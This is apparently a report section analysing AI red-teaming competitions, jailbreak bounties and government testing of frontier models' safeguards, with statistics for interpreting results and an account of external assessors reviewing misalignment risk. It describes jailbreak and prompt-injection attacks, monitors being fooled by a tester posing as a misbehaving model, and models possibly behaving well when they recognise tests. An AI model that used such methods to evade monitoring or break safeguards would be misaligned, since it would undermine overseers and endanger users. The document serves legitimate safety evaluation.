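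The injection arena of late 2025 succeeded this challenge and added the condition that the agent's final answer must not reveal the attack to its user. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five further rounds between early 2026 and August. It also describes a three-week public bounty with large prizes for attacking agents as companies deploy them.

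### Choosing tasks and building stand-ins

Organisers limit what they can find when they decide what to ask for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then tested the effect of instructions by simulation. They gave an AI attacker 45 versions of instructions that organisations had written for people, keeping the attacker and its method the same. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, nearly as much as changing the target model did (about 1.31).

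Instructions with examples led to success 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% without them. This comparison is weaker because the examples came from particular organisations' instructions, which also differed in other ways. People may also respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker. Still, the study's conclusion that coverage is "a design decision, not a discovery" seems right, and organisers should publish their instructions with their results.

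Organisers build a stand-in by keeping the decision that the model has to get right and replacing the dangerous content. One agent in the 2025 challenge acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 invented patients' records, and it was allowed to show each record only to the patient it belonged to. Another sold insulin under a price limit of $35 a vial, and entrants had to get it to sell at least 1,250 vials at $350 or more. Nobody gets hurt if an agent breaks its rule, and the breach is fairly easy to detect.

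It is harder to know whether a stand-in reflects the real danger. A company may have trained its model much more thoroughly to refuse help with weapons than to stay within a price limit, and a classifier trained to detect dangerous biology won't flag expensive insulin. In the injection arena, the organisers asked developers to switch off such filters, so the results apply only to the models themselves. Entrants could also see the whole conversation they were attacking, which a real attacker usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

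The realism of the tasks may also affect how often attacks succeed. Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents that used simulated tools such as email and shopping, but in only 2.5% on coding agents. The researchers suspect that this is partly because they built the coding tasks from transcripts of real work, which may resemble what the models saw in safety training. If so, an artificial task can make a model look more vulnerable than it is.

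Organisers could check a stand-in for dangerous questions by asking a small vetted group to try the same methods on the real ones. If the models ranked in roughly the same order both times, the stand-in would be a reasonable guide to which model was most vulnerable, though not to how often a real attack would work.

### Judging by machine and by people

The competition produced 1.8 million conversations, too many for people to read, so Gray Swan used AI judges that gave entrants an instant verdict. Experts from the AI Security Institute helped calibrate the judges and reviewed appeals. Instant verdicts let entrants learn from a failure and try again while they still remember what they did.

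Human review on appeal could correct only successful entries that the judge had wrongly rejected, because entrants who won by mistake had no reason to appeal. Before turning the entries into a benchmark, the organisers sensibly filtered them with a stricter AI judge. Having people check a random sample of accepted entries would also have let them estimate how many were wrong.

An AI judge reads text that the attacker wrote, so it can be fooled in much the same way as the model it is judging. The injection arena therefore removed the attacker's text from the transcript before the judge saw it. It also used ordinary software to check whether the agent had taken the forbidden action. The software only compared one command with another, so an attacker couldn't persuade it with an argument. An AI judge then scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on criteria such as whether it hid the attack,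 and the answer had to score above 7 on every criterion. Of the 41 tasks, 32 used both checks.

The organisers chose a pass mark of 7 from experience in earlier competitions and didn't tune it on the new data. The choice matters most for models that rarely fail. Claude Opus 4.5 failed only about 60 times in 12,000 attempts, so six mistaken verdicts would change its measured failure rate by a tenth. People could grade a few hundred answers in a day or two and see which pass mark best matched their judgement.

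### Duplicates and attacks that transfer

Contestants reuse their own attacks. In the injection arena, the organisers removed duplicates by computing a short fingerprint of each attack and deleting any that matched another on the same model and task. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, so this method removes only exact copies.

The researchers later grouped successful attacks by similarity and found 63 that were almost the same. One person had submitted all of them, and together they had worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on nine models. In a simple count they would be counted as 63 successes, although a developer would see them as one weakness. Organisers could group attacks this way during the competition, have a person settle doubtful cases, and pay extra for the first attack in each group. Entrants would then have a reason to look for a new method after finding one that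 works.

Some attacks, like universal jailbreaks, need few changes to work on another task. In the spring 2025 challenge, one template worked on 58% of the tasks against Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% against models from two other companies. The researchers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the competition. Most models broke the rules on nearly every task within 10 to 100 tries.

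Attacks mostly transfer from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the attacks that transfer may exploit instruction-following weaknesses that many models share.

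### Releasing the data

Attacks that beat the strongest model are likely to work on many others, so the most informative attacks are also the riskiest to publish. Gray Swan required entrants to keep their successful attacks private until 30 days after the spring challenge ended. It gave the sponsoring companies the full set of attacks, and the researchers planned to keep the benchmark's leaderboard private.

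The organisers of the injection arena gave different groups different levels of access to the data. Anyone can download the test environment and 95 attacks that worked against Qwen but not against any closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and the British and American government institutes received everything. This is a good compromise, though a small company that builds agents on someone else's model gets much less than the company that made the model. Outsiders can at least ask for an evaluation on the full benchmark.

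*GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI reused the arena's tasks to compare an automated attacker with the human entrants. The spring challenge had banned automation to keep the contest fair, but real attackers can use it, so comparisons like this one cover a threat that the contest didn't test.

### OpenAI's challenge on gpt-oss-20b

In its August 2025 contest, OpenAI asked for research reports rather than a large number of successes. Each team could submit up to five new problems, with files for reproducing them and an account of how the team found them. The nine topics included deception, sabotage, leaking data and behaving differently when tested. Most of the topics concerned the model's own behavior, so the contest was only partly about misuse.

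Human judges scored each problem from 0 to 10 on severity, breadth of harm, novelty, reproducibility and the quality of the method. Three of the seven named judges came from OpenAI. The others were Joseph Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and the researcher Neel Nanda. Limiting each team to five problems stopped teams from winning by submitting many problems, and asking for reproducible results made a lucky answer less likely to win. The workload was heavy, since 600 entries would have meant about 86 per judge in the 16-day judging period even if only one judge had read each entry.

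Ten teams won $50,000 each. One was the company Holistic AI, which concluded from its work that the agents built on a model need governing as well as the model itself. MCML, a research centre in Munich, reports that a team led by its member Shuo Chen reached the top 20 with a study of safety mechanisms that rely on a model's reasoning. Durner's favourite project at the closing workshop got the model to ignore its rules about whose instructions come first.

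### What open weights change

Because gpt-oss-20b runs on a good home computer, researchers can keep testing it after the contest ends, study its internals, and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. A company may change or withdraw a model it hosts, which makes old findings hard to check.

The same permanence means OpenAI can't recall a flawed release. It can publish a better model and warn people about the old one, but every existing copy keeps the flaw, and its owner may not want it fixed. OpenAI opened the contest on the day it released the weights, so entrants' findings couldn't affect the decision to release them. A contest on a hosted copy a month earlier would have lost some of the benefits of open access, but OpenAI could have acted on the results before the release.

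Entrants also weren't allowed to retrain the model or alter its weights. The rule kept the entries comparable, but it excluded the attack that most distinguishes open models from closed ones. OpenAI had tested that attack itself before the release by training the larger gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version didn't reach the High threshold. The card also reports that on most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model came close to this version's scores without special training.

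That test was far more relevant to catastrophic misuse than the contest was, because a developer that releases weights has to assume that someone will remove the safeguards. But its conclusion depends on the training methods of 2025, and OpenAI cannot take the weights back if someone finds a better method.

### Weedon's criticism

*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025), published in Tech Policy Press two days after the contest opened, praises OpenAI for asking outsiders for help but questions what it was asking for. Weedon, who has led red teaming at a games company, argues that looking for new and dramatic vulnerabilities neglects harms that are already happening, such as sexual abuse material, misinformation and unhealthy attachments to chatbots. OpenAI also hadn't made clear which problems it already knew about or whether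 it had dealt with them.

Weedon's point about known problems is a good one even for someone who cares only about catastrophes. Entrants can't tell which flaws are new without a list of known ones, and an old flaw that hasn't been fixed may be more dangerous than a new one. A contest still needs limits, and $50,000 would be poorly spent on a well-known problem. Other competitions cover everyday harms. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes one in which more than 350 people from nine countries tested four models for stereotypes in English and regional languages.

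The mix of entrants also limits what a contest finds. In the first round of a competition on image generators, which anyone could enter online, over 70% of participants were in North America and Europe and none were in Africa, according to Google Research's *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*. The organisers ran a second round in sub-Saharan Africa and held local events to attract participants.

Weedon also objects that nobody has settled who is responsible when an open model causes harm. OpenAI made the model but can no longer control it, while a company that builds a product on it may face legal claims over a flaw it didn't create. Arguably, the builder should bear some of the responsibility because it chooses where to use the model and can add its own filters. But it needs to know about the flaws to choose uses and filters well. A contest would help if its organiser sent builders a clear account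 of the confirmed problems and what to do about each, much as the OLMo panel changed that model's documentation.

OpenAI promised that the contest would help shape future safety tools and benchmarks, but did not commit to repairing anything in gpt-oss-20b. Attacks that worked on that model in 2025 should work equally well on it in ten years. Weedon wanted a report on which findings led to changes and which only led to more documents. Developers could provide part of this by rerunning a competition's attacks on their later models. When Dziemian and colleagues did so, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, although this doesn't show whether the competition caused the improvement.

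## Reading what a bounty or competition result shows

If someone breaks a safeguard and the company can reproduce the attack, the safeguard has a weakness, even if many other people tried and failed. A failure to find a break only puts an upper limit on how easily people like the participants could find one.

### What a null result rules out

Suppose n teams attack a safeguard. Each has the same chance p of breaking it, and one team's success or failure doesn't affect the others. All of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This would rarely happen if p were large, so a null result counts against large values of p. By convention, statisticians rule out any value that would produce a null result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit:

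p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 30 teams, the exact limit is 9.5%.

That is a weak guarantee. If each team's true chance of success is 1%, there is a 74% chance that all 30 teams will fail. But if 200 equally skilled attackers try after the release, there is an 87% chance that at least one will succeed. To bring the limit down to 1%, the company would need about 300 teams to try and fail.

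Chance alone could explain the difference between two of Anthropic's results. None of the 183 people in its first bounty found a universal jailbreak, while one of the 339 people in its public demonstration did. If everyone in both events had a 1 in 339 chance of finding one, the smaller group would still have found none 58% of the time. The events tested different systems, and these two results don't show which was stronger.

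Counting hours is often more useful than counting people. If testers find jailbreaks at a steady average rate, finding none in T hours implies, with 95% confidence, that a jailbreak takes them at least T/3 hours on average. OpenAI reported that FAR.AI spent 40 hours on the biological safeguards of ChatGPT agent and got past some layers but never all of them. Given that result, a complete jailbreak could still take such testers only 13 or 14 hours on average.

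### When the limit is too low

The 9.5% figure assumes that the teams work independently, but people who break models read the same papers and tend to try the same published tricks first. If the 30 teams fell into six groups and every team in a group tried exactly the same things, the company would in effect have run six tests, and the limit would be 39%.

Differences in skill are a subtler problem. The limit of 9.5% still holds for the teams' average chance of success, but a specialist team's chance could be much higher. If one team had a 90% chance and the other 29 had none, the average would be only 3%. One time in ten the specialist would fail too, and the company would report that 30 teams had found nothing. A well-funded attacker may be much more like the specialist than like the average entrant.

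Some entrants read the rules, experiment for an hour and give up. Their attempts add almost no evidence. A company can identify these entrants from its logs and should leave them out of the participant count, n.

The calculation also assumes that successful entrants report what they find and that the company accepts their reports. If only half of the successes reach the published result, the limit doubles to 19%. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give several reasons why successes might not be counted. Companies grade reports themselves, often by unpublished standards, and look better if they can say their models withstood testing. Someone with a valuable jailbreak might sell it. Other people never enter, such as a commenter they quote who was interested in OpenAI's biology bounty but thought a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". Their absence makes the entrants less representative, even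 if every entrant reports honestly.

Finally, a null result for one version of a system may not apply to the next, and developers keep changing their models and classifiers. Attackers also improve, so their chance of success can rise even if the developer changes nothing. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes two years of testing safeguards for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), during which the testers developed more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders made progress.

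### Estimating what nobody has found

When searchers do find flaws, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many remain. Suppose two teams search the same system separately. Team A finds 12 flaws, Team B finds 10, and 4 are on both lists. Team B has found a third of Team A's flaws, so it has probably found about a third of all the flaws. Since Team B found 10, the estimated total is 30:

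12 × 10 / 4 = 30

Together, the teams have found 18 different flaws (12 + 10 − 4), which leaves about 12 that neither has found. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

The method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams will find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. For example, suppose a system has 10 easy flaws, each of which a team finds 60% of the time, and 50 hard ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time. On average, each team finds 11 flaws, and about 4 are on both lists. The formula again gives a total of about 30, but the true total is 60. Most of the missing flaws are hard to find, which lowers the risk somewhat, but a determined attacker will look for them.

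The estimate can also be too high. If a bounty pays only for new findings, entrants will avoid areas that others have searched, and the overlap will be small even if few flaws remain. Small numbers make the estimate unstable. With 3 flaws in common instead of 4, the estimate would be 40, and with 5 it would be 24. As in a competition, slight rewordings of one attack should count as a single flaw.

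Despite these problems, the calculation is worth doing because it needs only the reports the company already has. If two good teams find ten flaws each and have none in common, the company should be worried, even if it can repair all 20 in a week, because there may be many more. It may also be that the teams searched different areas. OpenAI described what several groups found when they tested ChatGPT agent, but it didn't say how many findings they had in common.

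### Four searches of one product

ChatGPT agent is a useful case because OpenAI had several kinds of searcher test its biological safeguards in 2025.

| Searchers | Size of the search | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted experts | 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety | 179 submissions, 16 of them above OpenAI's risk thresholds |
| FAR.AI | 40 hours over two weeks | Three partial vulnerabilities |
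| AISI | Four rounds of attacks and repairs | Seven universal attacks |
| Bounty participants | No figures | No published result |

The contracted experts were asked to get answers that would matter in a real weapons project, and a subject expert guided the scoring. Their submissions are therefore better evidence about dangerous content than a count of prompts the model failed to refuse. After closer review, OpenAI decided that some of the 16 high-scoring submissions might contain only permitted content, and it says it patched the rest before release. The experts also reported 25 cases in which the model was too cautious, which an attacker would have no reason to report.

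FAR.AI found three partial vulnerabilities in ChatGPT agent, which led it to warn that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model while it reasoned and used tools, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. It still thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant than other models it had tested in a similar way.

Partial findings can become serious when someone combines them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI found in the same product and at first thought useless to an attacker. CAISI then combined them with an attack on the AI itself and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The case is a good reason to record small findings, although it involved a threat to users rather than a way to get help with weapons.

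AISI found the most serious problems, although it began testing on an older model, o3, with earlier safeguards. Its seven attacks also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, and OpenAI patched all of them. The table can't show that government testers are better than contractors, because AISI had more access and more rounds of testing.

### How AISI worked with OpenAI in 2025

AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards, and AISI would attack again. The two teams met about once a week.

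OpenAI gave AISI its internal policy on biological misuse, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It could also turn off individual safeguards so that AISI could test the others in isolation. It stopped its system from banning the testers' accounts.

AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change its software or how it enforced its rules, and others to retrain its classifiers. AISI also found configuration errors in OpenAI's product that let harmful inputs or outputs through unchecked. Testing only the model's refusals would have missed these errors, because they were outside the model.

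Giving testers generous access, including inside information, makes a failure to break the safeguards more reassuring and a success less alarming, because attackers without that access would probably find the task harder. OpenAI points out that some of AISI's findings would have been much harder for an ordinary attacker to make, though an attacker with months to experiment may be able to work out some of what AISI was told.

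By the end of the most intensive period, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many alarms that would probably have led to a ban outside a test. OpenAI checked its enforcement separately by sending two days of its contractors' red-teaming traffic to its enforcement staff, who banned the accounts. This is good evidence that the staff can spot intensive attacks, though a patient attacker would be harder to notice.

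### Why 9,000 hours didn't settle the matter

OpenAI reported more than 9,000 hours of work on GPT-5 by over 400 external testers and experts, according to CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025). Within five days of the release, the security company SPLX had run more than 1,000 attack scenarios and scored the default version 2.4% for security. Another company, NeuralTrust, said it had jailbroken the model.

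These results conflict less than they seem to. The 9,000 hours covered several subjects, including planning violent attacks, prompt injection and biological weapons, and the total doesn't show how much time went to each. SPLX tested how well the model would suit a business, including whether it stayed on topic, and the model scored much higher with better instructions. SPLX also sells AI security testing, so it stood to gain from a dramatic result.

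Davies has a more general explanation for such disagreements. When AISI attacked one model, breaking its safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. A company can therefore publish accurate, impressive results for the category it worked hardest on while people on social media quickly break the same model on something else. Results for different kinds of harm shouldn't be combined into one total.

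Time is still a useful measure if the subject and the testers stay the same. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took an expert 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a count of broken systems would have shown no progress.

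### GPT-5.6 and automated search

By 2026, OpenAI was also using large amounts of computing power to find jailbreaks. In automated red teaming, a program attacks a model and uses the response to adjust its next attempt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports more than 700,000 GPU-hours of this work, about what 1,000 A100 chips would provide in a month.

OpenAI tested the best universal jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks under the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0% of the tasks in OpenAI's first round of testing and none after the company added protections.

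The final 0% shows that the repair worked against one attack, not that OpenAI would find nothing if it ran the search again. AISI's results suggest that many attacks remained to be found. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, often within hours, and some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported by the launch, but AISI expected further testing to produce similar ones.

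OpenAI's search had either missed these jailbreaks or found them, but OpenAI had not yet blocked them. AISI probably succeeded partly because OpenAI's monitoring was weaker for cybersecurity. On a set of difficult test conversations, the monitors caught 94.8% of the dangerous ones about biology but only 80.6% of those about cybersecurity.

Four private companies also tested GPT-5.6 for over a month before its release. OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings but doesn't say how many there were. AISI's rounds are more informative because they show what happened after each repair. If testers keep breaking a system within hours, the repairs are blocking individual attacks without making new ones much harder to find.

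### What testers found in Astra

OpenAI repeated much of this work for GPT-6 Astra, with some different results.

| Method | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | One attack cut from 10% to 0% on CyberGym | New jailbreaks that gave help with exploits |
| Four private companies | Findings that OpenAI fixed before launch | No jailbreak that met the criteria |
| AISI | Universal cyber jailbreaks in every round | No jailbreak testing reported |
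| SecureBio's test of harmful biology requests | GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% | Refused 82.9% |

The automated search found jailbreaks in Astra, while the four private companies found none that counted, possibly because the standards differed. To count, a jailbreak from the private companies had to get help that OpenAI's policies forbid and leave the model able to do the work. OpenAI doesn't say whether the jailbreaks from its own search would have met that standard. Its internal testers also had an advantage because they could often read the model's reasoning and the safeguard policies. The outside companies could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request.

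Four failed searches are weak evidence. If the companies worked independently and were equally skilled, the upper limit on each one's chance of success is 53%, so a fifth company of the same skill could have had a better than even chance of succeeding. The testers were experienced, so their failure is stronger evidence than the failure of four random contest entrants, but it can't show that jailbreaks are rare.

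GPU-hours are a poor measure of testing effort unless the method stays the same. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated testing of Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, but this figure leaves out the computing used by the attacking models. Newer attackers also needed less computing to find the same number of weaknesses. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI searched less for weaknesses in Astra than in GPT-5.6.

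The outside results generally favour Astra. SecureBio found that Astra refused more dangerous biology requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, though it also allowed only 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a Gray Swan benchmark of planted instructions, attackers with 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Planted instructions are a different kind of attack from a jailbreak, but it is useful to see an improvement on tests that other organisations designed.

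The biggest gap is that OpenAI reports no AISI jailbreak tests on Astra. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites reports that AISI would not get access to test either company's new models. Since AISI had broken GPT-5.6 in every round, its results would have been the best check on whether Astra's safeguards were stronger against skilled people.

### What each method is good for

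Automated search is best at checking old attacks and trying thousands of variations on them, which people would find tedious and do less consistently. For Astra, OpenAI reran previously reported jailbreaks and found that none of the cyber ones produced a working exploit on its benchmark. But a program's attempts aren't independent, so a million failed attempts may all have missed the same kind of attack.

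Contracted experts can judge whether an answer is dangerous, and they remember a company's earlier models. This experience saves time but may lead them back to weaknesses they already know. Government testers can have the same expertise, and AISI has worked with several developers, so it can tell whether a safeguard is unusually weak. A bounty reaches people the company wouldn't have thought to hire, but usually gives them much less access.

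A sensible order would be to run the automated search first, so that people don't spend time on attacks a machine could find. Experts and government testers could then attack the repaired system, and bounty participants could look for whatever they missed. OpenAI uses all these methods, but outsiders can't compare its unpublished bounty results with the rest.

### A broken safeguard, a useful answer and a greater danger

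News of a jailbreak can suggest that a safeguard has failed, that the answers would help a criminal, and that someone is now more likely to get hurt. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Reproducing the attack is enough to show that the safeguard can fail, but showing that the answers are useful requires checking whether they are correct and whether the intended user could follow them. The CyberGym comparison is good evidence that the jailbroken model would be useful to a skilled attacker, since it could do nearly everything the ordinary model could. AISI warns that the share of harmful requests a model answers may not indicate risk, because the answers might be wrong or too difficult for a novice to follow.

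OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent was useful to novices by giving people without a biosafety background two one-hour quizzes about making dangerous biological agents. On one quiz, people without ChatGPT agent averaged 44.7% and people with it averaged 50.5%. On the other, the averages were 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so the study could easily have missed a small one. Participants used the product with its safeguards, so the small difference could have come from strong safeguards, an unhelpful model, or both.

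Showing that harm is more likely also requires knowing how many people would try and how much the model's help would raise their chances of success. Suppose 200 people want to carry out the same harmful project. Despite the safeguards, 5% of them get the model's full help, which raises a person's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds an average of 200 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful projects. Without safeguards, it would add 4. If the help didn't change anyone's chances, the model would add none, even if everyone had a jailbreak.

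AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a more detailed version of this calculation. A developer estimates how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards, then combines that estimate with its capability tests and threat models to estimate risk. A bounty can keep the effort estimate up to date after release. If people start finding jailbreaks faster, the estimated risk rises and the developer has to respond. The accuracy of the result depends on guesses about attackers, but the calculation shows which guess affects the result most.

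Those guesses can change the meaning of a test result. OpenAI's threat model for ChatGPT agent assumes that an attacker would need the model's help for weeks or months, and such a person wouldn't give up over seven extra hours of work. The main obstacles are the expert skill that AISI used in those seven hours and the risk of a ban. There is some evidence that dangerous people are trying to acquire that skill. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models. These reports show that the threat is real, but not how much the models' answers have helped.

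### What a report has to state

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, list the safeguards, document the evidence, and plan regular reassessments. It also recommends involving outsiders in gathering or reviewing the evidence. A report on a single bounty, competition or red-teaming exercise needs more specific information, because readers can't interpret the result without knowing how participants searched.

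The checklist below sets out that information and compares it with what OpenAI published about the four private companies that tested Astra. OpenAI could publish most of what is missing without helping an attacker.

| What the report should state | What OpenAI published about the four companies |
|---|---|
| The version, product and safeguards that people attacked | A special testing interface, but no version |
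| What counted as a success, and who judged it | Forbidden help from a model that could still do the work; OpenAI assessed the severity |
| How many people took part, what skills they had and how the company chose them | Four companies with experience of its earlier models, but no names or number of people |
| How many hours they worked and how many attempts they made on each subject | No figures |
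| What access they had that an ordinary attacker would lack | Feedback on which stage had blocked a request |
| All the results, including partial breaks and rejected reports | No jailbreak that met the criteria, and no count of lesser findings |
| How many findings different searchers had in common | No information |
| Whether the attacks set off alarms that would have led to a ban | No information |
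| What the company repaired, and whether the finders tested it again | A general description of its repair process |
| How useful the answers were, and to whom | A benchmark of exploit-writing ability, but nothing about novices |

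## Having outsiders check the company's work

A developer can publish everything on that checklist and still be evaluating its own model. It sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result, and makes money when it releases the model. This conflict of interest can affect the conclusion even if everyone is honest, because many results are ambiguous and the interpretation that suits the developer is often reasonable.

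*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a small example. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot, though by less than a factor of two. In a private version, it gave a best estimate slightly under two and said the real figure was probably lower but could plausibly be higher than two. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording wasn't false, but only someone with the private version could see how close the estimate was to two.

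### From reading the report to working in the building

The shallowest check is to read what the company publishes. Anyone can do this. A careful reader can notice a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence or a promise the company didn't keep, but can't tell what the company left out.

Outsiders can gather their own evidence by testing a model before release. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, using the same kind of remote connection customers use. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR had hoped to set an upper limit on the model's abilities quickly, but its tasks weren't hard enough. It judged, based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

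Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model is too late and too narrow. A model can do damage inside the company long before its release, as the Hugging Face incident showed. Much of the danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't examine by sending questions to a model. These objections are strong for misalignment but matter less for jailbreaks, where the released product is the right thing to test because that is what a criminal outside the company attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute got much further than an ordinary tester could because OpenAI also let it examine individual safeguards.

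A company can also show outsiders evidence that it doesn't publish. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, though not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the company's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion.

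An assessor working inside the company can check whether the documents match what staff and systems do, and can learn things that a review of documents would miss. One METR researcher spent weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Posing as a misbehaving model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to a progress report by METR (2026). METR thought current models would find this very hard, because the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had covered them too.

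Anthropic widened this access on October 15, 2026. Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reports in Japanese for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff got company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publication of its risk analysis.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's best-known review appeared five days later, although it began under older, more restrictive terms. It examined the claim in Anthropic's August risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Anthropic based this argument on eight main claims, including that the models probably lacked strong abilities they could use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment across many situations was very unlikely, and that the company could probably limit the harm from some other kinds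 of misalignment. Anthropic also included a review of the argument by Claude, which was not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but did not alter their conclusions.

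The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

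The reviewers could agree with the conclusion and still reject much of the argument. Suppose a company thinks there is a 1% chance that its model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it would try if able, and a 30% chance that monitoring would then fail. The total risk is 0.03%. A reviewer who distrusts the last two figures might raise them to 50% and 80%, which brings the total to 0.4%, many times higher but still fairly low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to cause the catastrophe, the company's figures give 1.5% and the reviewer's give 20%. The disagreement hardly matters for the weaker model, but it could decide whether the company should release the stronger one.

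Agreement about risk can also hide a disagreement about whether models have crossed a company's thresholds. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The October review dealt with misalignment, but several of its lessons apply to misuse. Someone reviewing a company's case that its model is biologically safe should ask whether the case depends on the model being too weak to help, because the next version may not be. They should also compare what the company says publicly about its monitoring with the incidents it kept private. Finally, they should check whether the company's methods would detect an increase in danger, perhaps by slipping a known jailbreak into ordinary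 traffic to see if anyone reacts.

Other parts don't carry over. A tester can attack a misuse safeguard and see it fail, but when someone looks for misalignment, the model may be behaving well because it recognises the test. Outsiders can therefore get firmer evidence about jailbreaks than about a model's hidden aims. But the danger from misuse depends on how many people want to do harm and how skilled they are, which an assessor won't find in the company's files.

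### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026 Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. On November 16 the company announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can bring it out, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.
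- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of the monitors.
- Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks judging how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
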